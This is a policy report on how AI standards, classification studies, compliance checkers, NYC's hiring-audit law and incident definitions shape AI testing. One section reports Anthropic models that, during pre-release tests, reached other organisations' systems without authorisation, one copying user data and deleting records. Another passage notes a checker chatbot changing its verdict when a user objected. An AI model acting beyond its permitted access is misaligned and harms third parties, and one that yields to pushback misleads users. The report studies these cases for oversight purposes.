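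### What counts as testing

Standards also define the thing to be tested. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing for AI systems, adapts the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI. The risk management draft takes its vocabulary directly from the older series. It defines testing as activities that aid the "discovery and evaluation of properties of test items". A test item is any "work product to be tested", and the examples include a software component, a whole system, a design specification and a user guide.

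Under this definition, a vendor that checks its ranker's user guide for mistakes has carried out testing. That check doesn't meet the Act's requirement, because Article 9 requires tests of the high-risk system. But the vendor could still test the ranking model, the text extraction software and the user interface separately and never run them together. The draft requires a test plan to be a written document that covers particular test items and to be included in the risk management file, where an authority can look for such omissions.

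"Evaluation" is even less settled. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the Act establishes evaluation "as a legal obligation without stabilizing its technical meaning". Their main example is that providers must evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models with standardised protocols, which the Act doesn't specify. Providers therefore have to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation while researchers still disagree about it. El Filali and Bedar think the lack of detail is deliberate, because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

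Their own paper shows the difficulty. It first borrows a definition of evaluation as tests that give early warning when a model approaches a dangerous capability. It then describes evaluation as building instruments that make a system's behaviour observable over time. Measuring a CV ranker's accuracy is evaluation only in the second, broader sense.

JTC 21's work will reduce this problem only for high-risk systems. The JRC notes that the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves out the duties for general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail for those models, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

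### The fast track

JTC 21's experts draft the standards, but the national standards bodies that appoint them have the deciding votes. Hallensleben (2025), in slides on JTC 21's work, also notes continuing input from the European Commission and from ISO/IEC. Under the normal procedure, a finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where the national bodies vote and comment. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text.

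In October 2025, with the standards well behind schedule, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. If the enquiry vote was positive, a standard could be published without a formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

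Some of JTC 21's experts objected that a smaller drafting circle and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement was especially hard to reach. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups could still make final comments on each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan to address the concerns, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

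The objection should be taken seriously because standards copy definitions from one another. If a committee publishes a flawed definition of harm and postpones dealing with the comments on it, providers may rely on that definition until the next version appears. Delay is also a problem because, without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what the Act's general words require, which is hardest for small firms.

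EN 18286 was the first test of the new procedure. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the draft failed the enquiry vote, so the shortcut didn't apply. ETUC reports that it missed the required approval both by number of countries and by population, and that it attracted 1,288 comments. The committee went through the comments, including at a five-day meeting in London in March, and the national bodies approved a revised text in a formal vote that closed in June.

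The open enquiry worked as CEN and CENELEC had promised, because national bodies could still stop a draft they disliked. The result also suggests that agreement among the experts in a working group does not reliably predict what national bodies will accept. It is not evidence about the small drafting group, which did not help write this draft. If a few more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft without resolving any of the 1,288 comments.

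EN 18286 was also published while prEN 18228, the source of some of its main definitions, was still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July. If the comments on prEN 18228 lead JTC 21 to change the definition of "harm" again, the two standards could define it differently. The table gives the latest recorded status of the main documents.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
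|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026; cited in the Official Journal and applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; datasets | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published 2023; proposed for European adoption but not for harmonised status |
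| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terminology | Published 2022; amendment on AI agents planned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness, statistical methods | Final ballot scheduled to end on 27 April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | Published 2023; listed as in development again in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Close to publication in November 2025; the series was listed as in development in July 2026 |

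The date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. EN 18286 is the only standard in the table that brings a presumption of conformity, and it covers how a provider organises its work. No harmonised standard yet specifies how to test a high-risk system for accuracy, robustness or bias.

### What the public record leaves out

Standards have no public drafting record like that of the AI Act, for which anyone can compare the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council line by line. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who said what. Outsiders can see that property damage moved from the definition of harm to a note, but not who proposed or opposed the move or what reasons they gave.

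DIN, the German standards body, lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 in its catalogue (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that this public interest doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

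Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It wants the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public. The European Commission answered that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

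That survey can't settle the dispute. ETUC reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and warns that they may not be representative. If all 49 who didn't respond worked for industry, a bare majority of the respondents would be only 38% of the committee. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with industry clients, and a count of members doesn't show who has the time to write the text. In slides for an event held by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and described its own right to give an opinion on drafts as having "limited teeth".

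In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's detailed reply but found that important questions about transparency remained. Her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness from the standards organisations. The Court has not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

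## Studies of how firms, tools and laws classify AI systems

A company usually has to decide for itself whether a legal definition covers its product, often before any court or authority has ruled on a similar product. Several research teams have applied the EU AI Act's definitions to real or invented products to see how often the answer is clear. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody can compare these answers with the tests companies later run. New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since 2023, so researchers and auditors have been able to examine what employers did.

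### A draft law and 106 business systems

In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 systems from a public library of business uses. The systems came from ten areas, including accounting, logistics and human resources. appliedAI and several partner companies had turned the draft Act into four questions: whether a product is an AI system, whether the Act applies to it, whether the Act bans it and whether it is high-risk. They judged 19 systems high-risk and 44 low-risk, thought one might be banned, and couldn't classify the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

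Four parts of the draft accounted for 35 of the 42 unclear cases: law enforcement (13), product law (12), employment (5) and critical infrastructure (5). Often a short phrase made the classification unclear. The draft covered AI used by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf", which might include a bank that the law requires to screen payments for money laundering. It also covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, which might include a chatbot that tells people how to peel a pineapple. Whether a program that finds security holes in computer networks is high-risk could depend on whether the customer runs critical infrastructure.

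appliedAI based the 40% figure on the Commission's 2021 proposal and later positions of Parliament and the Council, which predate the exemptions in Article 6(3) and the 2026 definition of a safety function. appliedAI acknowledges that some cases were unclear only because the library described the systems too briefly, and its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most of the 42 could turn out to be low-risk. The figure also reflects the doubts of one working group, and appliedAI left it to the institutions to find out whether different readers would agree.

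### The final Act and 628 start-ups

The closest study to a replication under the final Act is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), by the appliedAI Institute, a related non-profit. The Institute used a language model with web search to extract 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German start-ups. Five language models then voted on how to classify each use, and two people checked the results. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, they judged 142 (25%) high-risk.

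The two studies covered different products and used different methods, so the drop from 40% unclear to 11% doesn't show that the final wording is clearer. They also aren't independent, because Till Klein co-wrote both. The appliedAI Institute ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which makes its high-risk share too high by an unknown amount. Its *Risk Classification Database* (2024) leaves out the same exemptions and now holds 641 systems, with the earlier 106 as the first batch.

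The language models labelled 197 of the 559 start-ups (35%) high-risk. Human reviewers read the same descriptions and moved 55 of these start-ups to a lower class, a difference of ten percentage points. The gap might have been wider if the reviewers hadn't seen the models' labels first.

The appliedAI Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% doesn't apply to German start-ups. This doesn't follow, because the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the Institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its uses was. The start-ups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and spread randomly across start-ups, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴). High-risk uses probably cluster in certain start-ups, so the true share of uses is likely to be above 7%, but it is impossible to tell from the published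 figure whether it is above 15%.

Many of the hard cases depended on facts that can't be found on any website. Software that schedules shifts based on the expected number of customers may be low-risk, but it can become high-risk if it also uses the characteristics of individual employees. A clearer definition wouldn't help an outside reader classify such a product, though it might help the company that built it.

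### Engineers and lawyers

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied people who know their own products. They built an online questionnaire that follows the Act's classification rules and gave it to 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify a real system and let the other 67 work alone.

The observed employees had trouble with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Someone who knows the Machinery Regulation can easily apply its definition of a safety component to the AI Act, where the term means something else, without noticing the mistake. Several people also marked a system as banned because they imagined someone misusing it, although the question asked about its intended use. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of these 21 named the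 question about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment. Answering it requires knowledge of about 20 other laws.

Schnitzer and colleagues show that knowing a product well isn't enough to classify it. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had reached a similar result with the 2021 draft. Only the computer scientists on their team spotted some of the high-risk cases, and only the lawyer spotted others. A small firm with engineers and no lawyer could therefore miss a testing duty without trying to avoid it. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how many employees reached the right class, and for many systems no authority has said what the right class is. They also collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

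### Online compliance checkers

Such a firm may well turn to a free online tool. The most prominent one, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12. They ran six invented cases through each of the eight that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The cases were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered over the internet, a spam filter and a model used only for research.

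All eight tools gave a risk level and listed obligations. Only four stated the user's role under the Act, such as provider or deployer, although five included a question about it. Only two identified the object assessed, for example as a model or a system, although six included a question about which of the two it was. A list of duties can mislead users if it doesn't state which role the duties belong to. An employer that bought a CV ranker might start planning the conformity assessment, which is the provider's duty, while the vendor might read only about human oversight and monitoring, which are the employer's duties.

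The questionnaires are weakest on testing. None of the eight covers Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and seven of them also leave out Articles 9 to 14, on matters such as risk management and data quality. A vendor could therefore learn that its CV ranker is high-risk without learning that it has to measure the ranker's accuracy. Tao and colleagues point out that some of these tools are advertised only as a way to classify systems, so they may work as advertised, but the vendor still needs to know that there is a next step after classification.

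Some tools also got the law wrong. The TÜV Risk Navigator treated any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban applies to police use in public places. A company with a lawful private use could continue only by answering that none of the listed practices applied. Another tool avoided this error by asking explicitly about law enforcement. A chatbot classified one system as banned when the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected.

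The researchers filled in the questionnaires themselves, using fact sheets they had written. Ordinary users would probably make more mistakes, and none of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers made sense. But the team didn't establish a definitive legal answer for each report, so its figures show what the reports left out, not how often they were wrong. The team also chose the tools in September 2025, before the July 2026 amendment reworded "safety component".

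Better automation may help, but it is hard to tell how much. For *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 scenarios for testing automated classifiers. Their own classifier scored 0.85 on high-risk cases, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But the language model wrote each scenario to fit a particular class, so the benchmark has few of the borderline products that appliedAI had trouble classifying.

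### Twenty jurisdictions and five ways into scope

Companies that sell abroad also face other countries' definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no developer of the most advanced models. It covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals up to 30 July 2026, and sorts the definitions of general-purpose AI (or a related class, such as generative AI) by what brings a model into scope. The examples in the table are illustrations.

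| What brings a model into scope | A model it could cover |
|---|---|
| It matches a written description | One that can write, translate and program |
| It crosses a numerical threshold | One whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Somebody uses it in a certain way or place | One that a hospital uses to sort patients |
| An authority designates it | One that a regulator has named |
| It produces a certain kind of content | One that draws pictures for greeting cards |

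Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one definition. Fifteen rely on a written description, the kind of content or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical threshold and designation by an authority, and Korea adds the context of use. The type of definition can change how a given model is classified. The greeting-card model is generative AI under a definition based on content, even if its training took far less than 10²³ FLOP. A versatile model that steers robots and produces no text or pictures might fall outside the same definition.

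Many definitions also do not specify what an evaluator would have to examine. About half of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected describe a model, and four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. Most of the others mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". If a country attached a testing duty to one of these unclear definitions, the model's developer and the company that built a product on the model could each argue that the other was responsible for testing.

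For now the argument would seldom matter, because outside the EU none of these jurisdictions has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Of the 20 binding instruments in the collection, 15 don't define general-purpose AI. Nearly half of the non-binding ones do, but rewording a definition in a national strategy doesn't change anyone's tests.

The mapping covers what the texts require, not what companies do. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions don't describe the world as a whole. They also based their list of six features of general-purpose AI partly on the EU Act, which helps explain why only the EU's definitions have all six.

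### How many models cross a threshold

Even with a numerical threshold, the number of models covered depends on what the rule counts. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10²⁶ operations. According to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no developer headquartered in any of the 20 jurisdictions had trained a model that large by the end of July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below the threshold. This result partly reflects the study's design, because the team selected jurisdictions that had no such developer and located developers by their headquarters. The United Kingdom is included even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American.

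The table shows four imaginary models under three counting rules. Synthetic data here means training material that another model has generated.

| | Pre-training only | All training by the developer | All training, plus generating synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Model B | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Model C | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
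| Model D | 9 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Number above 10²³ | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Number above 10²⁵ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Number above 10²⁶ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the same set of models, the number above 10²⁵ FLOP is three times as high under the broadest rule as under the narrowest. Counting each released version as a separate model would raise the number further. For example, Model A would count five times if it had five versions.

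Real counts are less certain than this because they often rest on outsiders' estimates. An error of 20% is enough to put Model B on the wrong side of the threshold. Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold have the same problem, and also need an assumption about how developers will divide their computing between pre-training and later work. If later training takes a growing share, a forecast that counts only pre-training will fall further below the legal count.

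### New York City: what employers did

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define. The department published a first version of its rule in September 2022, revised it that December and changed it again after a second hearing, CIO Dive reported. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

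Under the final rule, a tool's score, ranking or other simplified output substantially assists or replaces discretion in only three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". Suppose two employers buy the same CV ranker. One weights the ranker's score at 40%, and experience and education at 30% each, so it must have the ranker audited. The other weights the score at 30% and the other two criteria at 35% each, so it needs no audit. But if most of the second employer's applicants have similar degrees and experience, the score will determine who gets an interview. Under the EU AI Act, the ranker would be high-risk in both cases.

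In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. With some help from the employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

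The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many of the employers needed an audit. If a quarter of the 267 used a tool covered by the law, 14 audits would mean that about a fifth of those employers complied. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, have decided that the rule doesn't cover its tool, be waiting for an auditor or be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample also over-represented employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, where the students were enrolled.

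The published audits were nearly all favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. The tools may have produced results that were this even across groups, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

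### Narrow definition, weak enforcement or non-compliance

The employers' replies are the best evidence that the definition reduced testing. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. But the 26 that replied, out of 391, may not be typical, and an employer that uses no software to rank applicants would truthfully give the same answer under any definition.

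Other employers seem to have misread the rule. Some told applicants that they didn't rely "solely" on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool whose score outweighs every other criterion. If such an employer had no audit and its tool's score carried the most weight, it broke even the city's narrowed version of the law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while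 the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years.

If these second-hand figures are right, the narrow definition can't be the whole explanation, because the state's auditors worked with the same law and found many more apparent breaches than the city did. Some of the 17 apparent breaches may concern missing notices rather than missing audits, so they don't show how many bias tests employers skipped.

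Weak enforcement and the narrow definition probably reinforce each other. The department relies on complaints, but applicants can't see whether an employer used a ranker, let alone whether its score counted for 30% or 40%, and inspectors can't tell from a website either. A definition based on something visible, such as whether the employer uses ranking software at all, would have made complaints and inspections easier. An employer that knows it needs an audit can also weigh a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, which the city rarely tries to impose, against the larger cost of a discrimination case.

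The evidence supports all three explanations but doesn't show how much each contributes. To find out, the city would have to ask a random sample of employers which tools they use and how much weight they give each score. Employers that give scores just less than the heaviest weight would be exempt under the definition, while those that give them the most weight and have no audit would be breaking the law. The city could easily miss a third group, employers that stopped using the tools in New York. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had done this while still using such tools elsewhere, so the law changed its behavior without leading to any test.

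## Incident reports: what the definition of an incident brings to light

New York City's inspectors could rarely tell from the outside which employers used a ranking tool. A law can avoid this problem by making companies report what goes wrong, but what they must report then depends on how the law defines an incident.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report every serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. The article doesn't mention testing, but a provider whose CV ranker rejected older applicants can hardly find out why without running the ranker on their applications. If the correction affects compliance, it may be a substantial modification,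 which requires a new conformity assessment. Article 73 requires none of these steps for an event that isn't a serious incident.

### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning" that involves an AI system and causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
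- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, and in May 2026 its page still had only the draft, so the interpretations below could change.

The draft defines causation broadly, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). An AI system causes harm directly if the harm would not have occurred without it, and indirectly if the harm is a secondary effect. In one example, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a credit score wrongly marks somebody as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. Many high-risk systems advise a person who makes the final decision,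 so without the word "indirectly" their providers could often blame that person and report nothing. The draft only covers harm from systems used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.

The words "serious and irreversible" are much narrower. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid fails and leaves a city without electricity for 12 hours. The disruption is serious, but engineers reverse it. The draft's criteria include whether somebody has to rebuild physical infrastructure and whether critical parts, such as substations, are permanently disabled. This blackout meets neither. The provider would have to report it only if it caused another listed harm, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stopped at home. However, the draft's examples of serious incidents include disruption to economic activities, which any long blackout causes. The Commission may therefore intend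 a looser reading than the Act's wording suggests. If the legislators had written "serious or irreversible", the blackout would clearly count.

A CV ranker that passes over older applicants for a year injures nobody, but age discrimination in recruitment can breach EU law that protects a fundamental right. The ranker's behaviour would probably count as an "incident or malfunctioning", because the draft lists misclassification as an example and advises against a strict distinction between the two terms. The provider might argue otherwise, because the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and this ranker has treated older applicants the same way since its launch.

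A provider also has to know about a problem before it can report it. Most reports are due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that never compares its ranker's results by age may have nothing to report, so incident reports depend on testing as well as leading to it.

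Even with full compliance, the reports would give the public an incomplete picture. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. It also argues that the definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it will probably lead to few reports, if any, before then. Older systems that remain exempt under the grace period may not lead to any after that either.

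### Advanced models, California and the OECD

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has separately required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines that the Code of Practice sets for these reports. Most match those in Article 73, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Article 3(49) doesn't list such breaches as a kind of harm.

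The Code also requires the provider to find out more than Article 73 does. The provider has to explain which model outputs led to the incident, which inputs produced them and whether any safeguards failed. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A provider would usually have to run the model again to answer these questions, so this duty comes close to requiring a new evaluation.

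California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Mengesha and colleagues describe this duty as narrower than the EU's because it applies to only a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't require developers to disclose incidents publicly.

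The OECD cannot make companies report, but its definitions cover more events than the EU AI Act's. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, and an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". If a grid-control system issues a dangerous command and an engineer cancels it in time, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but not a serious incident under the Act.

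The OECD's public monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, so counting hazards raises its total by 58%. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, had only 1,460 incidents, although its definition includes "near harm" events. The gap probably has more to do with how the two collect data than with their definitions. The OECD uses software to sort news stories and may count articles published more than four days apart as separate events, while the AI Incident Database relies on contributors' submissions and human editors.

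### Intrusions during pre-release tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In one incident, a model copied users' data and deleted records. The table applies each definition to these events.

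| Definition | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | A general-purpose model in a security test isn't a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Possibly | Copying or deleting data may breach data protection law or seriously harm property |
| Code of Practice | Probably, for a company that has signed it | Cyberattacks are among the cybersecurity breaches it lists |
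| SB 53 | Probably not | Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm |
| OECD | Counts as an incident, but nobody has to report it | The development of an AI system led to harm |

The second and third answers also depend on which model was involved. One was an internal research model. If Anthropic never releases it, the duty to report depends on whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company, which is disputed. The case for a duty to report is stronger for the models that Anthropic later released, because the Code's reporting commitment applies throughout a model's lifecycle. The EU rules might also not apply if all the affected systems and people were outside the EU, although the Act doesn't expressly say that the duty for general-purpose models covers only harm within the EU.

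Anthropic's response shows how an incident can lead to new tests. The company admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misaligned behaviour this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. The response doesn't show that any legal definition made Anthropic add these tests.

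The case also shows how easily a company can miss an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, one of which recorded a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Even the broadest definition would not have led Anthropic to report the January incident before finding it in August.

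### Crashes within 30 seconds of automation

The best data on how companies report incidents under a fixed definition come from US crash reports. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its order covers automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible.

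NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death. A near miss therefore doesn't count, but a vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it swerves and makes another car hit a wall.

The crash is reportable only if the system was "engaged" at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. If the rule covered only the moment of impact, a crash would not be reportable when the system had switched itself off a second earlier. The definition also includes failed attempts to switch the system on, so the system counts as engaged if a driver tries unsuccessfully to start it and hits a barrier 20 seconds later.

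The rule is based on timing, not cause, so it also covers crashes in which the automation played no part, such as when a driver turns the system off, looks at a phone for 25 seconds and hits a parked car. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that the 30-second window allows for the handover between system and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. It added that a very different window could make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

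The EU AI Act, by contrast, makes the duty to report depend on a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the harm. The provider is the first to judge whether that link exists. This should reduce irrelevant reports, but it also lets a provider that doubts its system caused the harm delay reporting or decide against it.

### The June 2025 change

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA changed the criteria for which crashes companies must report but kept the definition of "crash". The earlier criteria in the table come from two NHTSA summaries, one on driver assistance (2022) and a companion on automated driving.

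| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, severe crashes | Any crash with property damage or injury | Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away or a vulnerable road user struck; report due within five days |
| Automated driving, other crashes | Any crash with property damage or injury | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved; report due the following month |
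| Level 2 driver assistance | Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away or a vulnerable road user involved | The same list without tow-aways, and with a vulnerable road user struck; report due within five days |

Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light when another car rolls into it and causes $600 of damage. The taxi's operator had to report this crash before June 2025 but doesn't have to now. If the taxi rolls into the other car instead, the operator must report it under both the old and new rules. A crash in which a car using driver assistance hits a guardrail and needs a tow truck is no longer reportable if no air bag opened and nobody was struck or taken to hospital.

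As NHTSA intended, the new criteria mostly remove minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated vehicle. Automated vehicles have many such crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

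### The effect of the wording on the number of reports

Mengesha and colleagues warn that a count of incidents mixes how much people use a technology, how often it does harm when used, and how many of those harms get reported. Rewording the definition of an incident affects only the third. If a fleet's mileage doubles while a new threshold excludes half of its crashes, the number of reports stays the same.

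Jang grouped NHTSA's reports on automated driving into 2,450 distinct crashes and published totals by severity for the whole period and for 2021 to 2024. Subtracting the 2021 to 2024 totals from the overall totals gives the figures for January 2025 to August 2026. The table shows monthly averages, based on 42 months for 2021 to 2024 and 20 months for the later period.

| Outcome of the crash | 2021–2024, per month | 2025–August 2026, per month | Growth |
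|---|---|---|---|
| Evident injury or air bag deployment | 2.5 | 10.8 | 4.4 times |
| Tow-away only | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.9 times |
| None of these | 13.9 | 40.7 | 2.9 times |
| All crashes | 19.7 | 81.1 | 4.1 times |

The number of reported crashes quadrupled even though NHTSA had narrowed the criteria. The main reason is almost certainly increased mileage. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It therefore added nearly 30 million miles in about two months.

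The first and third rows allow a rough estimate of the new wording's effect. Nearly all crashes with an evident injury or an air bag deployment remained reportable, so their 4.4-fold growth reflects changes in mileage and safety more than wording. If the crashes in the third row had grown as much, there would have been about 61 a month instead of 41. The difference of about 20 a month could be the minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

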